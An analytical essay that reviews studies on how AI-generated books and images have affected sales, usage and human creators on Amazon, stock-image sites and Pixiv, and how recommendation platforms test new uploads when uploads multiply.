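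The most important difference between these surges and the one caused by language models may be the quality of the new items. In all three earlier cases, the new items came from roughly the same range of quality as the old ones. The extra songs looked less promising on average, but some reached the top of the charts. Self-published novels took a tenth of the bestseller lists, and new games were only slightly worse than before. This is probably because technology had mainly made it cheaper to record or publish a work and easier to find one. Somebody still had to write the song or the novel, and a person who spends a year on a novel usually has some reason to think it worth reading. Reimers and Waldfogel similarly argue that digitisation did not directly affect the quality of the underlying work. A language model can write the book itself, so it may change the range of quality as well as the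 number of books.

Suppose there are 1,000 items whose quality follows a bell curve, and the best 1%, or ten items, count as hits. Cheaper production then adds 2,000 more. The number of new hits depends on the average quality of the added items and on how widely their quality varies, as measured by the standard deviation (in a bell curve, about two-thirds of items lie within one standard deviation of the average).

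| Quality of the 2,000 added items | Expected new hits |
| --- | --- |
| Same average and spread as the old items | 20 |
| Average half a standard deviation lower, same spread | 5 |
| Average one standard deviation lower, same spread | 1 |
| Same average, half the spread | 0 |

In the last row, the work is as good as before on average but more uniform, and it yields no hits. This could happen if thousands of people ask the same few models for the same sort of book and get competent, similar results. All 2,000 items would still need trial exposure and would still crowd the lists.

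AI could also raise quality. Reimers and Waldfogel allow that it may help people write better books, or give writing ability to people who lack it, some of whom may have something new to say. The number of new titles a month in Amazon's Kindle store nearly tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and the store can be used to test which row of the table is closest to the truth.

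## Books and images after generative AI

Authors and publishers added about 100,000 English-language e-books a month to Amazon's store between 2020 and mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel counted them in each of the store's 30 categories and found the fastest growth in practical non-fiction. The store received nine times as many new travel books in the busiest month of 2025 as in the busiest month of 2022, and five times as many self-help books. Literature and fiction grew by only 30%, and education books declined slightly.

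To see how much of the growth in book releases came from AI, researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through a detector made by Pangram Labs. The detector found AI text in almost no books from before 2023. The share rose to 30% in 2023 and 45% in 2024, and passed 60% during 2025. These figures are roughly consistent with the rise in releases from 100,000 to 300,000 books a month since 2022, which would put the AI share at two-thirds if all the growth came from AI. A preview may not represent the whole book, since an author may write the opening by hand and generate the rest with a model.

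Reimers and Waldfogel measure usage by the number of ratings a book collects, projected to six years after its release to compare old and new books. AI books got 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Their average star rating was also lower, at 4.22 against 4.46. Many have hardly any readers. In the eight small subcategories that the first version of the study covered in full, one author had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total.

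### How readers can gain while the average falls

Readers ignore most books, so the average quality of new releases matters less to them than the number of good ones. In the earlier example, 1,000 items are joined by 2,000 more whose average quality is half a standard deviation lower. The table gives quality in standard deviations above or below the old average.

| | The 1,000 original items | All 3,000 items |
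| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0 | −0.33 |
| 200th-best | 0.84 | 1.21 |
| 10th-best | 2.33 | 2.46 |

The average drops because most of the additions are weak. The 200th-best item improves because about 180 of the additions are better than the old 200th-best. The 10th-best barely changes.

The Kindle data show the same pattern, with even less change at the top. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the study's first version, reports improvement in, for example, the 200th-best book released in a category and month, but none in the top 100. In the May 2026 revision, Reimers and Waldfogel treat the top 200 as one group and find no gain there either. The gains start below rank 200 and grow further down the ranking.

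These lower-ranked books do have readers. The first version estimates that a book ranked 100th in its category and month sells 2,291 copies on average over five years, and a book ranked 1,000th sells 397. A few big sellers raise both averages, and the medians are 686 and 57 copies.

### An estimate that kept shrinking

The study's estimate of the effect on readers, measured as a percentage change in consumer surplus, differs greatly between versions.

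| Version | Comparison | Change in consumer surplus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reimers and Waldfogel, January 2026 | Books of 2023–25 with books of 2020–22 | +21% with the actual number of releases, +53% if releases tripled |
| NBER, May 2026 | The same | About +5% and +10% |
| Reimers and Waldfogel, revised May 2026 | All releases of one year with that year's releases minus the AI books | +0.4% in 2023, +3.3% in 2024, +7.2% in 2025 |

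The January version reported a long-run gain of "a quarter to a half", once every book on sale was produced in the new way. This comparison attributes every change between the two periods to AI, including any growth in books written without it. It also assumes that the high release rate would last. The NBER summary uses the same comparison but reports much smaller gains, without explaining why. Both report that readers would have lost 13% if the number of releases had stayed the same.

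The May revision asks a narrower question, which AI detection made answerable: how much would readers lose if the AI books disappeared and everything else stayed as it was? Its model is similar to the one that Aguiar and Waldfogel used for music, and in it the gain depends on only two numbers:

gain ≈ (1 / (1 − a))^(1 − σ) − 1

Here a is the AI books' share of all usage of that year's releases, and σ measures how much books replace one another. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443. The published gains imply that AI books had about 1% of usage in 2023, 6% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The 7% gain is therefore another way of saying that AI books made up more than half of 2025 releases but drew about an eighth of the usage. If AI books had been 55% of releases and as popular as the rest, the formula would give a gain of about 56%.

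Even 7% probably overstates how much AI helped readers. The model compares books released in the same year and leaves out the millions already on sale, so the gain would be a smaller percentage of what readers get from books as a whole. The model also leaves out crowding, which offset about 40% of the gain from variety in Ershov's study of Android games. And the 2025 figure projects six years of ratings for books that had been out for between three and fifteen months. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) say in the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly". The new title replaces "quality" with "usage".

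### Who writes with AI

AI books could be unpopular because AI makes books worse or because weaker authors use it. To separate these explanations, Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. In 2023, an AI book collected 89% fewer ratings than a book without AI text, but only 35% fewer when both had the same author. Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. Authors who published their first book after 2022 used AI in more than 40% of their releases, while established authors used it in about 10%. Established authors whose earlier books had sold better used it less.

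By 2025 the gap had fallen from 89% to 78%, and the gap between books by the same author had narrowed too. Better models seem a likelier explanation than practice, because authors' earlier experience of publishing AI books made no significant difference.

The study finds no crowd-out. Authors who were publishing before 2023 released more books from 2024 on, and the latest version adds that their output without AI stayed stable. The number of ratings per human-written book also stayed about the same. But authors may be publishing more because each book earns less, and ratings are a poor guide to income.

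### Novels with daily sales

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, had better revenue data. One of the five largest publishers gave them daily sales figures for Amazon e-books, and they randomly sampled self-published genre fiction (mostly romance, fantasy, crime and science fiction) released between January 2023 and March 2026. They obtained the full text of 14,419 books and ran every chapter through Pangram's AI-text detector. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles, 12.1% of sales and 11.3% of revenue. Books with no AI text made up 62.9% of titles and 71.7% of sales.

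Over half of all new e-books contain AI text, but the 20% figure is lower for two reasons. Fiction contains less AI text than travel or self-help, and the sample leaves out books whose sales rank never reached the top 1.5 million, which removes most of the titles that nobody buys. The AI group's share of sales is also smaller than its share of titles at other thresholds. At 10% AI text, the group has 24.9% of titles and 16.1% of sales, and at 50% it has 15% of titles and 7.9% of sales.

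The least reliable group is the 17% of books with some AI text but no more than 25%. A book counts as free of AI text only if the detector flags none of its passages. Pangram reports a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied separately to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8% of wholly human novels would end up in this group by mistake, making up about a third of it.

AI-heavy books' share of the sample's sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of that period, they also made up 31% of the newcomers to the top 25 of each genre. Each top 25 consists of the best-ranked books in the sample, not those on Amazon's bestseller list.

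Some authors earn a lot this way. Eight titles under the most successful byline brought in $1.7 million before Amazon's cut, and the best-selling book sold 80,431 copies. Another romance writer reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and sold about 50,000 copies in total, or about 250 per novel.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books released grew 38.3-fold, the number selling in a quarter 19.2-fold, copies sold 7.3-fold and revenue 8.9-fold. They call this dilution, meaning that each book earns less because the number of books grows faster than the money spent on them.

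These figures can't show that, because the sample contains no books from before January 2023. Suppose authors released the same number of books every quarter, and each book earned $100 in its first quarter on sale, $50 in its second, $25 in its third and so on. After 13 quarters, the catalogue would be 13 times as large but quarterly revenue only about twice as large. Quarterly revenue per book would have fallen from $100 to about $15, even though new books earned as much as they always had.

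In the real sample, revenue per selling book fell by a little over half, less than in this example. The 38-fold growth does show that releases sped up. Roughly three times as many books came out in the average quarter as in the first.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also added up each title's revenue from advance orders and its first 90 days on sale, which avoids the problem by comparing books at the same age. Among books with at least one sale, this launch revenue was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. For books with no AI text, it was lower in seven of eight, so the decline can't be due only to poorly selling AI books lowering the average.

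This is the best evidence so far that authors who don't use AI are losing money to those who do, but the comparison starts in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, so it can't show whether launch revenue was already falling. Launch revenue for books with and without AI text also rose in 2024 before it fell. The group of books without AI text may also have changed. If some of the better-selling authors began using AI, the average for the others would fall even if no author lost readers.

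Chakrabarty and colleagues argue against a general slump by pointing to fantasy and horror, the genre where AI text appeared last and was least common. Launch revenue there rose by 35% for books with no AI text. That fits their explanation, but it is one genre, and a change in readers' tastes could also have caused the rise.

They also find that books with no AI text hold 88% of top-25 places where AI is rarest and 63% where it is most common. Some of this difference is expected, because AI books will fill more of the places when they make up more of the catalogue, even if they sell no better than before.

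### Kindle Unlimited

Dilution may be stronger in Kindle Unlimited, which costs subscribers $12 a month and includes about half of the store's e-books. A subscriber who tries a bad novel loses time but no extra money, so an unknown author with a cheap cover has a better chance there than in a shop. Authors share a revenue pool, so when a subscriber borrows an AI novel, the other authors get less.

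Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked genres by how many of their titles had been in Kindle Unlimited and compared the top and bottom groups. Books with no AI text had a larger share of sales than AI-heavy books in both groups, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the top group.

This comparison draws on only eight genres, with the middle ones left out, and the genres compared differ in many other ways. The sales data also don't separate borrowing from buying, so the study can't show whether the AI books gained their readers through the subscription. Chakrabarty and colleagues don't treat the difference as an effect of Kindle Unlimited. A direct test would need Amazon's figures for the pages subscribers read.

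### Stock images

The evidence on cause and effect is stronger for pictures, because one large stock-image site let AI images into some markets and kept them out of others. Businesses and journalists pay such sites a subscription to use photographs and illustrations. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept labelled AI images, but not under keywords for brands such as Starbucks, where it feared copyright trouble. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 keywords, 395 of them for brands, and measured the effect as

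effect = (change in open markets) − (change in closed markets)

Anything that affected the whole site, such as a new search page, should cancel out. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

The paper's headline figures are increases of 78% in monthly images and 39% in sales. These are changes in logarithms multiplied by 100, which approximate percentage changes only when they are small. A logarithmic change of 0.786 means multiplying by 2.19, a rise of 119%, which the text of the paper also gives. The table converts the main results to percentage changes and adds the revised estimates that Goldberg (2026) gave in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* for a talk in May.

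| Monthly measure | 2025 result in logarithms | 2025 result in per cent | 2026 revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New images | +0.786 | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +0.636 | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −0.217 | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers without AI | −0.247 | −22% | −29% |
| Sales | +0.390 | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −0.379 | −32% | −28% |

The rise in total sales is much less certain than the fall in sales for people working without AI. The site shows whether an image has ever sold, but not when or how often. Goldberg and Lam assume that an image sells in the month it appears. When they instead spread sales over later months, based on how long images usually take to sell, the rise in total sales shrinks from 48% to 13%, while sales of images made without AI fall by 34%. Total growth could be from 13% to 82%, but the loss stays between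 28% and 34%.

Sales of images made without AI fell more than the number of images, so each one sold about 15% less often. The number of artists working without AI fell by 16% in the six months after the announcement, before the new rules took effect, so some artists left because of what they expected to happen. Brand images are an imperfect comparison because, before the change, buyers bought 82% of new brand images but only 24% of other new images. If artists moved from the open markets to the closed ones, that would also inflate the measured effect. Goldberg and Lam got similar results when they chose the comparison group in other ways.

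Buyers got more choice, though how much more is unclear. The 2025 paper reports greater variety, measured with software that places similar pictures close together. The 2026 revision finds that AI images cluster in a narrow range, which may limit their value. It also finds that artists working without AI moved into niches.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) compares illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, a Japanese site for manga- and anime-style drawings, using every post from April 2021 to March 2023. On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan released an image generator for its NovelAI service that drew convincing anime pictures. It couldn't reliably draw the same character twice, so it was much less useful for comics than for single illustrations. By November, 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared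 with 4% of new comics.

Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among illustrators who mostly posted with links to sites where people could pay them, such as Patreon, and 9.4% among the rest. The most productive 1% cut back by about 15%, while the least productive half uploaded 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that beginners may have used AI for sketches or details without saying so. They think the gap between the most and least productive illustrators explains why earlier studies, which followed prominent artists, found larger falls of 21% to 38%.

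Fewer than 0.5% of established artists openly switched to AI, and newcomers posted about 90% of the AI images. Illustrators who arrived after the launch and worked mainly with AI each uploaded about 15 pictures a month, ten times as many as an established illustrator.

Viewers on Pixiv can bookmark a picture to save it. Kim and colleagues used the date of every bookmark to measure how much attention each picture received each month. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics. Illustrators earn from the audience they build on Pixiv, so losing attention can reduce their income.

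Most of the fall could have happened because the same number of bookmarks was spread over more pictures. If viewers saved as many pictures as before, and AI pictures made up 22% of the total and were as popular as the rest, other pictures would lose 22% of their bookmarks. AI pictures were fairly popular. In the first three months after upload, those posted by established illustrators drew 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for other illustrations.

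Most pictures on Pixiv show characters from existing games and series, such as Pokémon, so Kim and colleagues then compared these series. For each one, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. A series with a ratio of 0.3 lost about 30% more of its bookmarks per picture than a series with no AI pictures. For uploads, the difference was about 4% and could be due to chance. The evidence that AI competition took viewers' attention is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made artists draw less.

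The illustrators most exposed to AI also changed how they worked. Creators tag their pictures with terms such as "black hair" or "cat ears" so that people can find them. The 15% of illustrators whose usual tags had attracted the most AI pictures had been using tags with many AI pictures about 20% of the time, and that share fell by about two percentage points. Illustrators whose usual series had attracted the most AI pictures began drawing characters from more series, perhaps to reduce the chance that AI would flood all of them.

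Some of the change in tags might have happened anyway. When researchers select people for using certain tags unusually often, those people will, on average, use them less later, just as students with exceptional exam results usually do less well next time. The other 85% of illustrators used the invaded tags slightly more, which also fits this explanation.

The comparison with comic artists has a similar weakness to the one with brand images. If viewers tired of AI illustrations and turned to comics, the gap would overstate the loss to illustrators. The data also end six months after the launch.

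### Why books and images differ

All four studies find that AI sharply increased the number of items and that people bought, rated or saved some of the AI work. They disagree about whether AI work crowded out human work.

| Study | Output without AI | Usage or income per item made without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reimers and Waldfogel, e-books | Stable | Stable number of ratings |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, self-published novels | Not reported | Launch revenue down in seven of eight genres |
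| Goldberg and Lam, stock images | Down 20% | Sales per image down about 15% |
| Kim and colleagues, illustrations | Down 11% | Bookmarks down 28% to 32% |

In the first version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel suggested that the stock-image result might reflect artists switching to AI. An artist who switches stops producing images without AI, which looks like crowd-out in market-wide figures. Switching may partly explain the stock-image result, but it can't explain the Pixiv result, because Kim and colleagues followed individual artists there and almost none of them switched.

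A likelier reason is that AI pictures came closer to human work than AI books did. On Pixiv, AI pictures drew five-sixths as many bookmarks as other pictures in their first months, while AI books drew well under half as many ratings as comparable books. Someone who needs a picture of a businesswoman at a petrol pump can use any good one, whoever made it. Many novel readers follow particular authors and will still buy the next book in a series, even if many books by unfamiliar authors appear.

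Book output may also respond more slowly than image output. An illustrator who is losing viewers can post less the following week, while a novelist who has spent a year on a book will probably finish and publish it. The number of books could therefore stay stable for a few years after authors' earnings begin to fall. That would explain why launch revenue has fallen while output has not, and the output of established authors who don't use AI should then start to decline. The narrowing gap between AI books and others also suggests this. But the two book studies cover different books, and the general e-book market may be less affected than self-published romance.

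### Dilution as a copyright argument

American copyright law allows some uses of protected works without permission under a rule called fair use, which AI companies rely on to defend training models on copyrighted books. One of the four factors a court considers is the effect on the market for the original work. A rival product usually counts as harming that market when it copies or closely imitates the original. Under the market dilution theory, a model trained on a writer's books can also harm the market for them by helping people produce thousands of competing books, even if none of the new books copies a sentence.

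The US Copyright Office has endorsed the theory. Judge Vince Chhabria also took it seriously in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the 2025 case in which he gave his warning about AI-generated books, but he ruled for Meta because the authors suing the company had offered no evidence of such harm. He wanted evidence on whether AI books and human-written books compete in the same markets, how much this competition reduces sales, and whether the effect will grow.

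Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study as evidence on these questions. It shows that the two kinds of book compete for the same readers, at least in self-published genre fiction, and that AI-heavy books are taking a growing share of sales. It is uncertain how much of the fall in other authors' revenue these books caused, for the reasons above. The study also covers new books, while writers who sue usually complain about harm to books already in print. The stock-image results are better evidence of causation, but they concern images, not books.

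Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for signs that successful AI books draw on existing ones. They measured the share of each book made up of rare expressions, meaning phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a very large copy of the web. Among the 200 top-earning books in each group, the share was 41.6% for AI-heavy books and 37.2% for books with no AI text. For 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes, it was 19.1%. The gap between human-written bestsellers and prize novels is about four times as large as the gap between AI and human bestsellers, so much of the overlap may come from the conventions of popular fiction. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't show that a model copied any particular book.

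Even solid proof of dilution would leave open whether copying the books for training caused it. Competing with an author is legal, so the legal wrong, if there is one, is the copying. A court might therefore ask what would have happened if the company had trained its model only on licensed and out-of-copyright books. If that model could also write romance novels that sell, the market would have been flooded anyway, and the authors' losses wouldn't be due to the copying. None of the four studies compares models by what they were trained on.

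## Testing new uploads on viewers when uploads multiply

Amazon's customers and Pixiv's users mostly choose from search results, tags or bestseller lists. A platform with a feed has to choose for its users, and the surest way to learn whether people like a new upload is to show it to some of them. Zou and Xu argue that this method will fail once there are enough uploads. Their argument is mostly arithmetic, so it is easy to check. Several platforms have published results from live tests of ways around the problem.

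### How staged testing works

With Zou and Xu's made-up round sizes, the feed first shows the tide video to 100 viewers. It then compares the completion rate, the share who watched to the end, with a bar such as the average for similar videos. If the video falls short, the feed stops promoting it. If it does better, the feed shows it to 500 more viewers and, if it passes another comparison, to 2,500 more.

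Platforms test uploads on viewers because viewers' reactions are easy to collect and fairly accurate, and no platform could hire enough editors to watch everything. Testing in stages saves viewing time, since most videos drop out after 100 views.

But each trial view uses up some attention, and Zou and Xu derive a limit from that:

information per item ≤ c × ε × X / N

X is the platform's total number of views in a day, and ε is the share of them that the feed uses for testing, so ε × X is the number of trial views. N is the number of new uploads. c is the average amount one trial view reveals about quality, measured in bits, where one bit settles a fifty-fifty question.

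A single view gives little information about a video. If a video is equally likely to be one that 50% of viewers finish or one that 40% finish, seeing whether one viewer finishes it gives about 0.007 bits. Determining which kind it is therefore takes at least 137 views, and more in practice, because later views partly repeat the information from earlier ones.

Suppose a platform has 10 million views a day and uses 10% of them to test new uploads. If uploads rise from 10,000 to 100,000 a day, the number of trial views each one gets falls from 100 to 10.

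After 100 viewers, the measured completion rate of a video with a true rate of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. The 10-point gap between that video and a 40% bar is therefore two standard errors. After ten viewers, the standard error is 16 points and the gap is only about 0.6 standard errors. This treats the 40% as exact, which is reasonable for an average over thousands of videos. If the feed instead compares two new videos with true rates of 50% and 40%, both measurements are noisy, and the gap is 1.4 standard errors after 100 viewers each and 0.45 after ten. The better video then gets the lower measured rate about 7% of the time with 100 viewers each and about 25% of the time with ten.

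If the platform kept testing each upload on 100 viewers, testing would take up more viewing as uploads grew. If tests take 10% of viewing today, a tenfold rise in uploads would fill the entire feed with untested videos.

### When good uploads become rarer

Zou and Xu expect most of the extra uploads to be mediocre, which makes even an accurate test less useful. In their example, a test passes 90% of good videos and 10% of mediocre ones. If the share of uploads that are good falls from 5% to 0.05%, the share of passing videos that are good falls from about 30% to under 0.5%.

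Their calculation covers one round of testing. The table follows 50 good videos through three rounds with the same pass rates, first among 1,000 uploads and then among 100,000.

| | 1,000 uploads, 50 good | 100,000 uploads, 50 good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good share after round 1 | 32% | 0.45% |
| Good share after round 2 | 81% | 3.9% |
| Good share after round 3 | 97% | 27% |
| Trial views used in all three rounds | 295,000 | 17.6 million |

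More rounds of testing help, as long as a mediocre video that got lucky once is no more likely to get lucky again. But the platform uses sixty times as many trial views to find the same 36 good videos.

Zou and Xu's toy model combines the two problems. Items pass through three layers, with 100, 500 and 2,500 viewers per item, and each layer has a fixed total number of trial views. At the start, 5% of uploads are good. When uploads triple and the number of good ones stays the same, nearly everything in the top layer is still good. At ten times the uploads, about 12% of the top layer is good, and at a hundred times, about 0.1%. If good content also grows a hundredfold, the share is about 10%, twice the 5% before testing.

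All the parameters are illustrative, so Zou and Xu tried halving and doubling each one. The growth in uploads at which the good share falls below half ranged from about threefold to about fortyfold. They then doubled three parameters at once in the platform's favour: the share of good content, the gap in completion rates and the number of trial viewers. This raised the threshold to between fiftyfold and nearly two-hundredfold, but users would then spend 20% of their time on tests.

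The direction of the result is therefore more believable than any particular number. The hundredfold case comes from Zou's team, which can make a hundred times as many videos if it skips its checks. Uploads across a whole platform probably won't grow that much, because many are phone clips that already took only a few minutes to make. Deezer's daily uploads rose by about 70% in 15 months, and the number of new Kindle books tripled in about three years. Neither service is a video feed, but both increases would be survivable under the model's main settings.

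The model also omits much of what real platforms do. It gives every upload the same test, and the feed has no information about an item until viewers react.

### Stopping early and testing fewer

Testing every new video on 100 viewers is wasteful, because if the first 30 abandon a video, showing it to another 70 is probably unnecessary. Many platforms use Thompson sampling instead. For each item, the software keeps a curve of how likely each possible success rate is, where success might mean a click or a finished video. An item with no data has a wide curve, which shifts and narrows as successes and failures come in. Whenever a viewer arrives, the software draws a random number from each item's curve and shows the item with the highest number. Weak items soon stop being shown, while items with little data still get a chance.

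Google uses this kind of testing to choose the still image for a short video when its creator hasn't picked one. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that "satisfied" clicks, those followed by longer viewing or a like, rose by 1.72% per showing compared with always using a frame from the middle of the video. Showing the candidate frames at random lowered them by 0.86%. Testing helps here only because the software quickly acts on the results. However, the software was choosing among fewer than ten frames from one video, which is much easier than choosing among thousands of new videos.

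A more direct answer to Zou and Xu is to test only some uploads. In *Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) study a platform where many items arrive at once and soon expire. They show that once the number of new items exceeds roughly the square root of the number of views, the platform should pick a random subset, test it properly and ignore the rest. With a million views, that means testing about a thousand items, whether 10,000 or a million arrive. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of a thousand random items will score about 0.999 on average, so viewers lose almost nothing.

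Jia and colleagues tried a variant on Glance, a service that shows content cards on phone lock screens. Its marketing team makes hundreds of cards an hour, and each lasts at most 48 hours. Users spent 4.32% more time on the cards and clicked 7.48% more than with Glance's existing recommender system.

Their mathematics assumes that the spread of quality is known and stays the same, and that top items aren't vanishingly rare. A surge in weak uploads breaks these assumptions. If 5% of uploads are good, a random thousand contains about 50 good ones. If only 0.05% are good, there is a 61% chance that it contains none. All of Glance's cards came from its own staff, so the trial provides little evidence about a platform open to everyone.

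Random selection is hard on creators too. If 100,000 videos are uploaded and only 1,000 can be tested, 99% never get a trial viewer, however good they are.

### A better starting guess

Thompson sampling needs a starting curve, called a prior, for an item that nobody has seen. Engineers often use a flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, with an average of 50%. This is far too optimistic where even popular items get a click from only one viewer in twenty. Many systems make the problem worse by learning from new data only every few hours, so they keep treating a bad item as promising until the next update.

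Engineers at Roblox, a platform where developers publish their own games, simulated adding an item that succeeded 1% of the time when the best existing item succeeded 9% of the time. If the new item's score is a random number between 0 and 1, it exceeds 0.09 about 91% of the time, so the new item would take about 9,100 of the next 10,000 views.

*Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases a new item's prior on how often the platform wants that item to beat the current best one. A formula sets the prior average far enough below the best item's success rate to produce that frequency. For a frequency of 10%, the gap is about 1.3 standard deviations of the difference between the two items' draws. As real data arrive, the prior matters less and the item's own results matter more. In the simulation, this method produced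 9.5% more total successes than the flat prior.

The live test ran for 20 days on the thumbnails that advertise games. Whenever a developer added a thumbnail, the old system discarded all its data on the others and restarted with flat priors. With the new method, the share of showings that went to thumbnails that didn't win fell from 64.1% to 50.6%, and the share of showings that led to a proper play session rose by about 0.2%. Part of that gain must come from keeping the old data, but the test can't separate that part from the rest.

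Roblox chose to give a new thumbnail a 10% chance of being shown, even though a 3% chance found winners as often. One reason was that a 3% share hardly showed up on developers' dashboards, which made developers feel that the system was ignoring their work.

This test was also easier than a flood of uploads would be. About 72% of the added thumbnails went on to win, presumably because developers add one only when they think it is better. The target applies to each new item separately, so if 50 items arrive together with a 3% chance each, at least one will beat the old favourite on about 78% of draws. The platform would therefore have to keep lowering the target as uploads grew.

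The prior can also differ from item to item. Pinterest, whose engineers choose a subset of new uploads to test, estimates each one's engagement rate as

estimate = (m × prior + e) / (m + n)

where e is the number of times people have engaged with the item, n is how often the platform has shown it, and m sets how many showings the prior is worth. Gudmundsson and colleagues first based the prior on how people had engaged with the uploader's earlier work. That favours established creators, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose m is 200, and two uploads would each attract 6% of viewers. One comes from a known creator with a prior of 6%, and the other from a newcomer with the average prior of 3%. After 100 showings and six engagements each, the estimates are 6% and 4%. The newcomer's upload needs 400 showings to reach even 5%, and Pinterest may have dropped it by then.

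Relying on a creator's record helps when uploads multiply. If somebody uploads 20 videos and each gets ten trial viewers, the platform has only ten reactions to each video but 200 to that person's work. However, anybody with a bad record can open a new account. To remove the advantage of doing this, the platform has to start all unknown accounts with a low estimate of quality, including those of honest beginners.

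Pinterest later replaced the uploader's record with a model that predicts engagement from the item and from information outside the platform. For example, shops send Pinterest their sales data, and engineers found that using these data to identify top sellers and popular merchants was very effective. This also helps merchants who are already successful, even if they are new to Pinterest.

However, the system doesn't appear to be shutting out newcomers. Showings of new content rose by a total of 350% after Pinterest began the work in 2024. From 2024 to 2025, the number of new items that got enough engagement within 28 days for the platform to judge them reliably rose by 41%. The number of successful content providers, meaning those whose content won more than a certain share of all engagement, rose by 99%. The 41% and 99% increases were measured without a control group, so other changes on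 the site may explain part of them.

Pinterest tested whether new content was worth showing by limiting some users to items created before the experiment began. Other users could also see new items, and the platform randomly removed an equal number of items from their pool to keep the comparison fair. The benefit of new content, measured in successful visits, was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America and 49% larger elsewhere. Gudmundsson and colleagues changed much more than the priors between the two years, including the ranking models, so this is evidence for the whole system, not the priors alone.

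Predicting quality from the item alone seems to add less than testing it on viewers. Before Google started testing thumbnails live, it used a model that scores images to pick a better fixed frame, which improved various measures by 0.04% to 0.08%. It later used the model's scores as priors and gave recent clicks more weight. Together these changes raised satisfied clicks by another 0.11%, mostly on new uploads. Live testing had brought a gain of 1.72%. Predicting the quality of a whole video is a different task, and it becomes harder when anyone can make a video look expensive.

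### Choosing who sees the test

A cookery video shown to people who only watch football will fail its test even if it is excellent. In *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) describe a check they added to Google's short-video recommendations. For each new video, the software estimates what share of viewers are satisfied and how uncertain that estimate is. It skips any viewer whose predicted chance of being satisfied is more than two standard deviations below the estimate. If 30 of the first 100 viewers were satisfied, the cut-off is about 21%, so somebody with a predicted chance of 15% isn't shown the video.

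Trial showings fell by 20%, users liked the tested videos more, and the pool of videos the system could recommend grew by 10%. That is about 37% more recommendable videos per trial showing. The check doesn't use the creator's identity, so it has no built-in preference for established creators.

Engineers at Taobao, the Chinese shopping service, wanted its video feed to show people categories that they hadn't seen in the previous 15 days. The cruder approach of adding random videos from those categories barely changed the number of new categories that users saw (+0.12%), and video views fell by 0.17%. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. In *From Waste to Discovery*, Fan, Meng and colleagues (2026) trace this to the ranking model, which overestimated clicks by about 4% for familiar categories, 15% for unfamiliar ones, and 24% when the system artificially boosted the unfamiliar videos.

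Fan and colleagues then tried a method that needs fewer resources than testing. The ranking model scores hundreds of videos for each request but shows only a few. They saved the high-scoring videos that users never saw, kept them for 30 days, and considered those from unfamiliar categories again for recommendation. Users saw 3.47% more new categories and finished 2.62% more videos.

In this experiment, "new" means new to the user, so the videos may be old. The method also depends on the ranking model having enough information to score a video with confidence, and the model lacks that information for a fresh upload from an unknown creator. The method needs time as well, since five-sixths of the gain disappeared when Fan and colleagues saved videos for only one day. For fresh uploads, the random version is more relevant, and it suggests that forcing more unknown videos into a feed does little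 good unless something helps to choose them.

### Guaranteed views, bounties and paid promotion

Creators may put less work into a video if they expect nobody to see it. In a purely theoretical paper, *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, Nguyen (2025) proposes that platforms promise every newcomer a fixed number of early views, publish the score needed to pass, and pay a one-time bounty to those who reach it.

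Where the platform sets the bar for passing affects how much creators gain from improving their videos. Suppose a creator gets ten guaranteed views and needs at least three people to finish the video. If the true completion rate is 20%, the chance of passing is 32%. Raising the rate to 30% increases that chance to 62%, a strong incentive to improve the video. Going from 60% to 70% increases it only from 98.8% to 99.8%. Nguyen recommends a bar that 30% to 70% of newcomers pass. She also shows that the platform should give the guaranteed views as early as possible, because creators value early views more and the timing doesn't affect how much the platform learns from the test.

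The bounty makes up for the fact that creators get only part of the revenue their work brings in:

bounty = (1 − creator's share) × V / P′

V is the total value of a small improvement in quality, and P′ is how much that improvement raises the chance of passing the test. A creator who gets all the revenue needs no bounty, but one who gets half has only half the incentive to improve quality, and the bounty supplies the rest.

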